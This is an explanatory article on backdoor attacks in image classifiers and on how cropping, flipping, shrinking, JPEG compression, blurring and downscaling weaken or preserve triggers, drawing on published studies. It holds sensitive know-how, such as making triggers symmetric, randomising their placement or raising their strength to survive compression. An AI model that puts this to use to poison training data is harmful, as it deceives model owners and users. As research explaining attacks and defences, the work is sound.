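# How backdoor triggers in image classifiers survive preprocessing, augmentation and compression

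## Backdoors, triggers and the processing an image goes through

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled examples. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in such a network during training. When an image carries the trigger, which is a particular pattern or alteration, the network outputs a label the attacker chose. The network performs as its owner expects on all other images, so testing it on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor.

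Software usually compresses, resizes or crops an image before it reaches a classifier, and training programs also flip and shift images at random. These steps change pixels, including those that make up a backdoor trigger, so they can destroy the trigger, but they can also leave it working. Processing during training can also teach the network to respond to altered copies of the trigger. The outcome depends on the kind of trigger and on when the processing happens.

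### A corner patch on 75 photographs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. To make a network classify images as "bird", for example, the attacker picks 75 training photographs at random, overwrites a 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of each with a black-and-white pattern, changes their labels to "bird" and returns them to the collection. The victim then trains a network on the collection as usual.

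Most of the 75 photographs show horses, trucks, ships and other things that aren't birds. Only the corner pattern predicts the label "bird", and it does so perfectly, so the network learns to associate the pattern with that label. The attacker can then stamp the pattern on almost any picture, and the network will classify it as a bird. Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective with about 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set.

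A backdoor can have very little effect on a classifier's normal performance. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger in images of handwritten digits, and the network's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers report three figures for almost every attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants it to match that of an honest model. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images, leaving out those that already belong to the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. In notation close to that of Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking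 the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, let S be the operation that adds the trigger, C the trained classifier, y the true label of image x and t the target label:

ASR(S) = Pr( C(S(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

Papers define success rates and poisoning rates differently, which matters when comparing their results. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes images from the target class in its formula for the success rate. With ten equally common classes, an accurate and harmless model would then have a success rate of about 10%. Poisoning rates also depend on which images are counted in the denominator. Turner and colleagues often give poisoned images as a share of the target class alone, so their 6% is 0.6% of all of CIFAR-10.

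### The families of trigger

The corner patch is a local trigger, confined to a small region. Most later designs are global triggers, which spread a fainter change over the whole image.

The simplest of them is the blended pattern. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second picture k, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the image x by the formula αk + (1 − α)x, where the blend ratio α sets how strongly k shows through. In one face-recognition test, they drew sunglasses on 57 training faces at a ratio of 0.2, faint enough to be hard to notice. They then used fully opaque sunglasses at test time, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. A test trigger can therefore differ from the training trigger and still work, at least when the difference makes it stronger.

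*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp as its trigger, which adds no new content to the image. The attack draws random displacements on a coarse 4-by-4 grid, interpolates them smoothly across the image and shifts each pixel by the result, using the same warp for every image. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses colour quantisation, which cuts the number of shades in each colour channel, by default from the usual 256 to 32. It then applies dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours to hide the visible bands that quantisation creates.

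*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduces FTrojan, which alters an image's spatial frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness or colour changes across it. FTrojan adds a fixed amount at one middle and one high frequency of the colour channels, where human eyes are less sensitive. It uses both frequencies because filters that remove fine detail can erase the high one.

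*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents ISSBA, an attack in which a neural network hides a short text string in an image as faint noise that differs from image to image. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking carrier is called steganography.

Clean-label attacks are those in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. A network learns very little from a patch on a correctly labelled image of a bird, because it can already predict the label from the bird. Turner and colleagues therefore perturbed the bird images slightly to make them hard for a network to recognise before adding the patch. In other clean-label attacks, the trigger is itself a faint perturbation.

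These attacks also differ in what the attacker is assumed to control. In ISSBA and the attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker can alter training images but cannot control how the victim trains. WaNet and BppAttack, as published, give the attacker control of training as well. Nguyen and Tran used that control to show the network randomly disturbed warps with correct labels, because without them it tended to learn pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. An attacker who controls training also chooses the crops and flips applied to the training images, which a data-only attacker has to guess.

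### From poisoned file to trained network

Most of the processing discussed in this literature consists of five operations. Cropping keeps one rectangle of an image. In training, programs often pad the border first, so a random crop shifts the image by a few pixels. Flipping mirrors the image, usually left to right. Resizing uses the existing pixel values to compute a grid with more or fewer pixels. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. JPEG compression shrinks the file by storing fine detail coarsely, so the decoded picture resembles the original but doesn't match it pixel for pixel.

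A photograph of a horse that an attacker has chosen to poison goes through the following steps.

1. The attacker adds the trigger and changes the label. Pixels change, by design.
2. The attacker saves the picture. A lossless format such as PNG preserves every pixel, while JPEG changes them.
3. A website hosts the file and the victim downloads it. Copying alters nothing, but pixels change if the site re-encodes, resizes or crops its pictures.
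4. The victim's software decodes the file and resizes the picture to the network's input size, for example 224 by 224 pixels. Pixels change unless the size already fits.
5. The training program applies augmentation, random changes such as crops and flips that teach the network to ignore them. Pixels change again, and differently each time the picture comes round.
6. The program rescales the brightness values to a standard range and passes the result to the network. The numbers change but the pattern stays.

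Many experiments skip the second and third steps. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, object that in most invisible attacks the model is trained directly on the poisoned pixels, although real datasets are compressed at some point. Work on web data supports them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied collections of web addresses and captions, such as the five-billion-entry LAION-5B, where each user downloads the pictures long after the list was compiled. They calculated that an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of the pictures in one such dataset by buying expired domains for 60 dollars. This attacker would control the pictures but not the captions, and so could not do the relabelling in the first step. They proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture, but acknowledged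 that the check would also reject pictures that had been harmlessly re-encoded, resized or cropped.

The order of the first and fifth steps also matters. An attacker who controls only the training data must add the trigger before augmentation, which runs on the victim's machine and can cut off or move a corner patch. Turner and colleagues kept to this order. In their study of trigger location, Li and colleagues cropped the clean images first and then stamped the patch, so it covered the same pixels in every poisoned training image. Because this training includes no displaced patches, the resulting network may be more sensitive to displacement than one trained on images stamped before augmentation.

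### From camera to prediction

One way to get a trigger into an image at test time is to put it on a physical object and let a camera record it. Distance, angle, lighting and focus then determine the pixels. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This result comes from a single photograph, and the training conditions were favourable because the training signs appeared at many scales and angles, with the trigger sized to fit each one. Nguyen and Tran photographed screens that displayed warped images, and report a success rate near 100% despite poor picture quality.

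Alternatively, the attacker edits a digital file and submits it directly. This avoids the camera and lets the attacker choose a lossless format. In either case, the later steps resemble those of training. Pixels change when the device or an upload service compresses the image, when the receiving software resizes or crops it, and when the operator applies test-time preprocessing, such as a blur or flip intended to disable triggers. Random augmentation is not normally applied at this stage, so the network processes a single version of the image once.

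### Three questions about survival

Li and colleagues define the transformation robustness of an attack as its success rate after a transformation T has acted on the triggered images:

R_T(S) = ASR(T(S))

R_T(S) is the probability that C(T(S(x))) equals the target label for images x of other classes, where S adds the trigger before T transforms the image. If T is a left-right flip, R_T(S) is the share of stamped and then flipped images that the classifier C assigns to the target class. T can also be a chain, such as a resize followed by JPEG compression. C depends on what happened to the training images, so the same trigger and transformation can produce very different values of R_T(S). A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which images the experimenter altered.

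When processing changes only the training images, enough of the trigger must survive for the network to learn it. If the network hasn't linked the trigger to a label, even an intact trigger has no effect at test time. In one clean-label experiment by Turner and colleagues, random flips and crops during training made a one-corner patch essentially ineffective.

Preprocessing defences alter only the test image, after the network has learned the intact trigger. They work if the damaged trigger no longer activates the backdoor. Li, Chen and Chen removed the high spatial frequencies from triggered test images, and the success rate of invisible attacks fell sharply. A low success rate here means that the altered trigger no longer matches the one the network learned. The backdoor is still in the network, and an attacker who finds a way to deliver the trigger undamaged can use it.

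Whether a backdoor survives is harder to predict when training and test images undergo the same alteration. The network is trained and tested only on what remains of the trigger, which may be enough for the backdoor to work if it is consistent across images. In their main experiments, Li, Chen and Chen passed every image, clean or poisoned, through the same compression program. On CIFAR-10, with a small network (ResNet-18) and a compressor that is itself a neural network, FTrojan's success rate was 12.5% and WaNet's was 77.6%. Both attacks reached nearly 100% when their own designers tested them without compression.

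Some attacks use compression artifacts as their trigger, which works as long as the clean images have none. When all the images went through the same compressor, two such attacks succeeded only 23% and 27% of the time on CIFAR-10.

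## What happens when flips, shifts and resizing move the trigger

A flip, shift or resize can disable a trigger while leaving all of it visible. A patch that was in the bottom-right corner during training may appear at test time in the bottom-left, a few pixels further in, or at a smaller size. This is positional mismatch, and it arises only when training and test images are transformed differently. If the victim's software enlarges every image from 32 to 224 pixels wide, a 3-pixel-wide patch becomes 21 pixels wide in both training and testing, and the network learns the larger patch.

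In their 2020 study of trigger location, Li and colleagues define a trigger's location and appearance using the smallest box that contains it. The location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel, and the appearance is the colour and arrangement of the pixels inside. A shift changes only the location, added noise changes only the appearance, and shrinking an image usually changes both.

### Moving a corner patch

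Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. They stamped a 3-by-3 black-and-grey square in the same corner of a quarter of the training images and gave those images the target label. At test time, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the square in its training position, but less than 50% of the time when they moved it 2 or 3 pixels.

That distance is under a tenth of the image's width, but it is about the width of the patch, so a square moved 3 pixels sideways no longer overlaps its old position. A weakly learned backdoor cannot explain the drop either, because a poisoning rate of 25% is far above what such attacks need.

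A left-right flip moves the patch much further. A square in the last three columns of a 32-pixel image lands in the first three, 29 pixels away, with its pattern mirrored. Li and colleagues tested three attacks against flips and an operation they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. ShrinkPad-2 shrinks a 32-pixel image to 30 pixels and ShrinkPad-4 to 28. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, with VGG-19 first and ResNet-34 second.

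| Attack | No change | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque corner square | 100 / 100 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 22.7 / 14.9 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Corner square at 20% opacity | 100 / 100 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 40.8 / 18.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger | 95.6 / 98.7 | 95.7 / 98.8 | 67.1 / 24.2 | 3.7 / 4.8 |

The second row uses the blended attack of Chen and colleagues, but with a small square instead of a pattern covering the whole image. All these results therefore concern local changes to the image or patterns fixed to particular places in it.

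The clean-label attack serves as a control for flipping because its trigger is symmetrical. A mirrored image carries the same pattern in the same place, and flipping had no effect on the attack's success. Flipping therefore harms a backdoor only if it moves or reverses the trigger. Some later attackers have made their triggers symmetrical for this reason. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does so by mirroring a faint random pattern.

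Flipping the photographs lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the networks still recognised the pictured objects even though they had stopped responding to the flipped trigger. To find out why, Li and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The influential pixels lay mostly on the patch when it was in its usual place, but mostly on the pictured object after ShrinkPad-4. Across 100 test images, the internal channels that mattered most for a shrunken triggered image also resembled those for the clean image, so the network was processing the picture much as if the trigger were absent.

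A trigger that covers the whole image can also lose most of its effect when it is moved. When Li and colleagues used a single optimised noise pattern as the trigger, flipping cut its success rate from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, and ShrinkPad-4 cut it to 12.4% and 6.2%, respectively. Such a pattern depends on the position of every pixel, and a flip changes nearly all of those positions. Other global triggers, including WaNet's smooth warp, are far more robust.

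### Where a shrunken image can land

ShrinkPad usually changes the trigger's position as well as its size. Shrinking a 32-pixel image to 28 leaves 4 spare pixels in both width and height, so the smaller image can start at any of 5 columns and 5 rows, giving 25 placements. Only the placement at the bottom right returns the patch to its original corner. Even there, the patch has shrunk from 3 pixels wide to about 2.6 (3 × 28/32), so its edge falls partway through a pixel and mixes with the photograph.

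If all placements are equally likely and the backdoor responds only to a patch in the right corner, the attack should succeed 1 time in 25, or 4%. The measured rates are close to this, ranging from 1.5% to 4.8%. For the opaque square, they are below 4% and barely above the roughly 1% that remained after a flip. The smaller patch probably failed most of the time even when it landed in the right corner, so its size must have mattered as well as its position.

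ShrinkPad-2 leaves 2 spare pixels in each direction, which allows 9 placements, and the patch is 2.8 pixels wide. A trigger that worked in only one placement would succeed 11% of the time, but every measured rate is higher, from 14.9% to 67.1%. On VGG-19, the rates are equivalent to the opaque square working in 2 of the 9 placements, the faint square in nearly 4, and the symmetrical trigger in 6. The triggers must therefore sometimes have worked when they were slightly out of place. This agrees with the position test, in which success dropped steeply over 2 or 3 pixels but did not vanish after a shift of one pixel. Four of the 9 placements leave the patch within one pixel of its corner in both directions, compared with only 4 of the 25 under ShrinkPad-4.

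Shrinking images by two pixels (ShrinkPad-2) also affected the two networks differently. The symmetrical trigger still worked 67.1% of the time on VGG-19 but 24.2% of the time on ResNet-34, though both networks had learned it almost perfectly. Shrinking by four pixels defeated all three attacks on both networks.

In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) found the same weakness in a related attack. The researchers rebuilt an attack that alters a small square in the bottom-right corner, with a different strength of alteration for each of four target classes. Shrinking and padding cut the attack's success rate from 87.4% to 12.9%. Flipping cut it only to 57.9%, far above the 1% that Li and colleagues measured, and cropping followed by resizing had no effect. One possible reason is that training had included flipped and cropped triggers, but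 the comparison did not test this.

Photographing a trigger can unintentionally create a similar mismatch, because the trigger looks smaller from further away. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) tested this by printing some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographing them from near and far. The ordinary patch attack failed on these photographs, but a version trained on randomly flipped and shrunken triggers worked. The test used only a handful of photographs, and printing and rephotographing an image changes its colours and sharpness as well as its size.

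### Noise and colour changes that leave the trigger in place

The effect of moving a trigger is clearer when compared with changes that leave it in place. Li and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the triggered images and tested them on ResNet-34. At the strongest setting, where the noise had a standard deviation of 20 on the 255-level brightness scale, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 36%, but the opaque square still triggered the backdoor 100% of the time.

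The square's black and white pixels differ by 255 levels, but this high contrast can't fully explain why the trigger survives noise. At 20% opacity, the same square adds a difference of at most 51 levels, and it still succeeded 99.5% of the time under the strongest noise. The network seems to pick out a pattern easily when it always appears in the same place, even if each of its pixels is unreliable.

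A network that misclassifies most noisy photographs may assign some of them to the target class even without a trigger, and Li and colleagues don't report how many. This could inflate the success rate at the strongest setting, but hardly at the weakest, where clean accuracy was still 91.2% and the square also had a 100% success rate.

Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also had little effect. Attack success never fell below 92.6% for any of the three attacks at any strength tested, and it stayed at 100% for the opaque square.

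Appearance does matter if the trigger becomes faint enough. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept the black-and-grey square in its corner and varied the grey. The attack succeeded far less often as they darkened the grey towards black, which erases the pattern. Brightening the grey had no significant effect. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger similarly still worked when made more opaque.

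### Altering the trigger but not the face

The flip and ShrinkPad tests all changed the photograph along with the trigger. *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) avoided this by altering the trigger before inserting it into an untouched photograph. Any change in the success rate then comes from the trigger and what it covers, not from damage to the rest of the picture.

Pasquini and Böhme took a publicly released face-recognition network that already contained a backdoor. The network distinguishes 2,622 people, and its trigger is a semi-transparent patterned square that covers part of the image. With the square unaltered, the attack succeeded on 89% of 2,622 test faces, one per person, and on nearly 100% of 1,000 faces of people outside that group. The researchers then rotated, resized, slanted, shifted, recoloured or partly erased the square, and recorded the success rate as each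 change grew stronger.

Attack success declined steadily under most alterations. Shrinking the square reduced success much more than enlarging it by a similar amount. One possible explanation, which Pasquini and Böhme did not test, is that a shrunken pattern has fewer pixels to hold its detail, whereas an enlarged one loses none. The result fits the ShrinkPad figures, where a slightly smaller patch seems to have failed even when it stayed in its original corner.

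The attack generally succeeded less often the farther the square was shifted, but more often when the square moved towards the centre of the image. Success also peaked at shifts in multiples of 8 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suggest a link with JPEG, which divides images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

They also erased parts of the square. Removing the outer or bottom-right part weakened the trigger about as much as removing the same number of pixels at random, while removing the inner or upper-left part weakened it much more. The network evidently relied on some regions of the trigger more than others, so whether a crop or an obstruction disables a trigger depends on which part it removes as well as how much. The upper-left part may also have mattered because erasing it could uncover some of the face.

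The attack worked best on images where the square did not touch the face. But many of those images showed small faces that the original network, without a backdoor, identified correctly only 54% of the time. Even with no trigger present, the backdoored network assigned 32% of them to the target person, compared with 3% to 6% of the other images, so part of the measured success had nothing to do with the trigger. The problem was worse in a second network, which estimated people's ages. The attack's success rate there never fell below 40%, even when the researchers had erased the trigger completely.

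Pasquini and Böhme judged the attack "somewhat robust" because no imperceptible alteration brought the success rate below 50%. This is compatible with the drop in success after a shift of 2 or 3 pixels, even though that drop suggests a less robust attack. Three pixels is the full width of Li and colleagues' patch, and anyone comparing the two images closely would notice the shift.

Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the trigger beside their faces in front of a webcam. An on-screen frame showed them where to hold the trigger, and the program took the picture when the two lined up. The printed trigger succeeded about as often as the digital one under the same alterations, though with lower confidence. The on-screen guidance, which an attacker would not get from an ordinary camera, may explain why the printed trigger did better than the patch in the photographs of printed CIFAR-10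 images.

### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to position

This sensitivity may seem odd, because convolutional networks have a reputation for recognising things wherever they appear. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trace part of that reputation to a confusion between two properties. Let A be an image, g a shift and f a network or one of its layers:

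equivariant: f(g(A)) = g(f(A))

invariant: f(g(A)) = f(A)

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so if a patch moves 3 pixels to the right, the filter's response to it also moves 3 pixels to the right. This property, called equivariance, preserves information about the patch's position, which later layers can use. A network would respond to a trigger wherever it appeared only if that information disappeared before the final decision.

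A network's last layers can make its decision depend on where a feature appears. In older designs such as VGG, these layers are fully connected, with separate weights for separate positions. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced these layers in VGG-16 with global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. With shifts of 50 pixels, the average relative loss in performance fell from 0.09 to 0.05. ResNets already use this kind of averaging, but a flip still disabled the corner patch on ResNet-34 as thoroughly as on VGG-19.

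A network can also get information about position from the edges of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing area with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, counted how many of a filter's weights are applied to each pixel. Suppose a filter 2k + 1 pixels wide slides along a single row, centred on each pixel in turn. It applies all 2k + 1 weights to a pixel well inside the row, but only a + k of them to the pixel at position a, where the edge pixel is position 1 and a is no greater than k. With a filter 5 pixels wide, k is 2, so the filter applies 3 weights to the edge pixel, 4 to its neighbour and 5 to pixels further in. In two dimensions, a 5 × 5 filter applies 3 × 3 = 9 of its 25 weights to a corner pixel.

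A filter can therefore respond to a pattern in one corner and miss the same pattern in another. Kayhan and van Gemert showed this with a one-layer network that had a single 5-by-5 filter, followed by an operation that keeps only the strongest response and discards its location. The network learned to tell without error whether an identical patch was at the top left or the bottom right. Larger networks could do this far from any edge, with ResNet-18 still able to judge location 128 pixels from the border. In a 32-pixel-wide image, every pixel is within 16 pixels of a border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compares ways of filling the missing area and finds that zeros provide more information about position than mirrored, repeated or wrapped-around pixels do.

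A trigger patch in the corner always appears beside the same band of zeros, so a network can learn the patch and the border as one pattern. If the patch moves 3 pixels inwards, the photograph surrounds it instead. ShrinkPad complicates this by adding its own black border. None of these researchers measured how much the border contributes to a real backdoor, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

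Networks can also miss a feature after a small shift because they reduce the size of their internal maps. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) describe a detector that responds only when a feature is exactly centred. If the next layer keeps only every second position, it registers the feature at even positions and misses it at odd ones, and averaging over the whole map afterwards can't restore the missed response. InceptionResNetV2 reduces its maps 60-fold in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only 1 in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

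The effect shows up on ordinary photographs. When Azulay and Weiss shifted images by a single pixel, one version of ResNet-50 changed its top answer 14% of the time if they moved the crop window, and 29% of the time if they moved a shrunken photograph against a black background. Such shifts may also disrupt a small trigger because it has few pixels, though Azulay and Weiss did not test triggers.

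Newer designs such as vision transformers can still be sensitive to shifts, because they cut an image into square pieces and the standard version adds a learned code to each piece that records its position. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer designed to be unaffected by shifts. It gives the same answer about 99% of the time when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel and wraps around at the edges. It is also considerably more stable than similar models under realistic shifts, but it requires more computation.

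### What the network saw in training

A network's architecture lets it detect where a pattern is in an image, but training largely determines whether it uses that information. Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted images teaches networks to ignore shifts only in images much like those in the training set. A network can therefore tolerate shifts in photographs of horses and still be sensitive to shifts in a pattern that always appeared in the same place during training.

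Biscione and Bowers tested how well networks recognise objects, rather than triggers, in places where they had not seen them during training. They put small pictures, 50 pixels wide, at the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels wide, trained several networks to recognise them there, and then moved the same pictures around the canvas. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained location. Among the networks trained from scratch, only DenseNet-121 did consistently well elsewhere, and most of the others lost accuracy after a short shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did much better at new locations. Biscione and Bowers attributed this to the random crops used in pretraining, and they confirmed that networks could learn to ignore position from simpler pictures spread across the canvas.

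Networks could also lose this ability. One had learned to recognise rendered objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, but this fell to about 80% after further training with the same objects in a single location. It had apparently learned to ignore the areas where objects no longer appeared.

When a trigger is stamped in one corner, the training images likewise show it on only one side. Li and colleagues added the patch after the random crops, so their results describe a trigger that had not moved at all in training.

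Varying the trigger's position during training can keep the attack working when the trigger moves. *Explainability Matters*, a 2021 study of backdoors in medical images, compares a trigger fixed at the centre of the image with one placed at random. The study reports that with random placement in training, the attack succeeded at least 96.3% of the time wherever the trigger appeared.

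## What JPEG compression, blurring and downscaling remove

JPEG compression, blurring and downscaling weaken fine detail most, so their effect on a trigger depends largely on how sharply it changes from one pixel to the next. They can remove the detail that the network learned even when the trigger stays where the attacker put it.

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness varies across an image. When the brightness along a row of pixels rises and falls in a regular wave, the frequency f is the number of cycles per pixel. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels has a frequency of 1/32 and looks like soft shading. The shortest wave a pixel grid can hold repeats every 2 pixels, one light and one dark, so its frequency is 1/2.

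Every image and every trigger is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. A faint pattern that alternates at each pixel consists almost entirely of the highest frequencies. A small white square contains the whole range, with low frequencies making up its overall brightness and high frequencies its sharp edges.

### How JPEG compresses a picture

The JPEG standard, published by the telecommunications committee CCITT (1992), leaves the choice of colour channels to the software. The other steps below follow the standard's main lossy method.

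1. The software converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It often halves the width and height of the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly. This is chroma subsampling.
2. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero.
3. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, turns the 64 values in a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one fixed wave pattern the block contains.
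4. The software divides each coefficient by the matching entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs these numbers into the file without further loss. Many are zeros, which take up little space.
6. To decode the file, a program multiplies each number by its table entry, adds the wave patterns together, restores the 128 and converts the channels back to red, green and blue.

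Chroma subsampling can erase a trigger before any rounding. If neighbouring pixels alternate between slightly red and slightly blue at constant brightness, averaging four pixels into one colour value cancels the differences. FTrojan, the attack that alters selected frequencies, puts its trigger in the colour channels, which are the ones that chroma subsampling reduces.

For pixel values s(x, y), the transform in the third step is:

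S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here x, y, u and v all run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value. Larger u and v mean finer waves across and down the block.

Most of the remaining loss comes from rounding. A coefficient S with table entry, or step, Q comes back as Q × round(S/Q), so anything smaller than half a step becomes zero. CCITT set no default tables, but an annex in the ISO/IEC (1993) edition gives two examples based on experiments with human vision, which the textbook chapter *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* reproduces. In the top row of each table, the brightness steps go from 16 to 61, and the colour steps reach 99 by the fifth entry.

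Most software offers a JPEG quality setting up to 100, a scale that the JPEG standard doesn't define. Quality 50 usually uses the standard's example quantization tables unchanged. Quality 75 halves the quantization steps in those tables, and quality 95 cuts them to about a tenth.

### A faint pattern on a flat block

Suppose an attacker adds a wave that rises and falls by about 8 grey levels to a block of uniform grey. If the wave matches one of the DCT's patterns, with u and v both at least 1, the squared cosines sum to 4 in each direction. That pattern's coefficient is then ¼ × 4 × 4 × 8 = 32, and all the others are zero.

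At quality 50, the quantization step for the finest pattern (u = v = 7) is 99. A coefficient of 32 divided by 99 is 0.32, which rounds to zero, so the block decodes as plain grey. The step for a broad pattern (u = v = 1) is 12, and 32/12 is 2.67, which rounds to 3 and decodes as 36. The broad pattern survives with a strength of 9 levels, slightly more than the attacker added.

The next table repeats the calculation at higher quality settings.

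| Quality | Step for the fine wave | Fine wave after decoding | Step for the broad wave | Broad wave after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 0 levels | 12 | 9 levels |
| 75 | 50 | 12.5 levels | 6 | 7.5 levels |
| 95 | 10 | 7.5 levels | 1 | 8 levels |

The fine wave therefore disappears at quality 50. At quality 75, its coefficient of 32 is more than half a step, so it rounds up to a full step and the wave becomes stronger than it was before compression. JPEG removes components that are small compared with their step. Because the steps are largest at high frequencies, it usually, but not always, removes high-frequency components. An attacker could make the fine wave survive quality 50 by raising its strength above 12.4 levels.

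### Why textured blocks behave differently

JPEG rounds the sum of the photograph's coefficients and the trigger's, so the same trigger can survive in one block and disappear in another. Suppose the trigger adds 32 to the coefficient at the finest frequency, where the rounding step at quality 50 is 99. If a patch of grass already has a coefficient of 40 there, it rounds to zero without the trigger. With the trigger it becomes 72, which rounds to one step and decodes as 99, so JPEG enlarges the change from 32 to 99. If the grass has a coefficient of 60 instead, the trigger raises it to 92. Both 60 and 92 round to one step, so JPEG removes the change.

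If the photograph's coefficients fell evenly across the rounding interval, the trigger would push 32/99 of them, or about a third, over a boundary. It would then appear at roughly triple strength in a third of the blocks and be absent from the rest. Its average strength would be unchanged, but it would no longer be a regular pattern. At the low frequency, where the step is 12, the trigger would change the coefficient in every block by either 24 or 36.

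In smooth areas of real images, such as sky or skin, the coefficients for fine detail cluster near zero, so these areas behave like the flat block. The same faint trigger can therefore disappear from a photograph of a plane against the sky but partly survive in one of a frog among leaves.

### Blurring

Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels with weights that follow a bell curve, whose width, σ, is measured in pixels. Unlike JPEG, it involves no thresholds. It multiplies every wave of frequency f by a fixed factor:

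exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel keeps about 98% of the strength of a wave 32 pixels long, 73% at 8 pixels, 29% at 4 pixels and under 1% at 2 pixels. It weakens the waves that make up the photograph by the same proportions, but most of what makes an object recognisable is in the longer waves.

Blurring weakens a small patch less than its size suggests. The same blur turns a plain white 3-by-3 square on a dark background into a soft spot whose centre keeps roughly three-quarters of the original contrast. If the square has a pattern of black and white pixels, the blur removes most of the pattern but leaves the spot. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that an attack using a visible corner square still succeeded more than half the time after blurring, while WaNet did not.

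Although WaNet's warp is smooth, much of its visible effect consists of fine detail. Moving part of a picture by a fraction of a pixel changes little in areas of even colour, so the changes are concentrated along edges, where brightness varies quickly.

### What downscaling discards

When software reduces an image from 224 to 32 pixels across, each new pixel is as wide as 7 old ones. The shortest wave the smaller image can represent is two pixels long, which is 14 pixels in the original. The downscaling method determines what happens to shorter waves.

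Good resizing software averages neighbouring pixels first, which works like a blur. Averaging over 7-by-7 areas, for example, practically removes a one-pixel checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 10 levels lighter and darker. Each area has 25 pixels of one kind and 24 of the other, so its average differs from the background by 10/49, or about 0.2 of a level.

Cruder software keeps one pixel from each area and drops the others. Short waves then reappear as longer ones, an effect known as aliasing. If the software keeps every s-th pixel, a wave of frequency f appears in the new image with this frequency:

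| s × f − nearest whole number to s × f |

The vertical bars denote absolute value. For a checkerboard that alternates every pixel, f is 1/2. Keeping every second pixel gives a frequency of 0, because every remaining pixel comes from a square of the same colour, so the checkerboard becomes a uniform change in brightness. Keeping every seventh pixel gives 1/2 again, and the small image shows the checkerboard at full strength. Attackers can also exploit aliasing by hiding a pattern that becomes visible only after resizing.

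Blurring or compression removes less of a fine pattern if the image is enlarged first. Enlarging a 32-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels stretches a wave 2 pixels long to 14 pixels, and a blur with σ = 1 then leaves about 90% of it. The same blur applied before enlargement leaves under 1%. Anyone reporting a robustness test on small images therefore needs to state whether the blur or compression came before the resize.

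### How the median filter differs

A median filter sorts the pixel values in a small window, usually 3 by 3 pixels, and replaces the central pixel with the median. Because it selects a value instead of averaging, it doesn't scale each frequency by a fixed factor, and its effect on a trigger depends more on the trigger's shape than on its frequency content.

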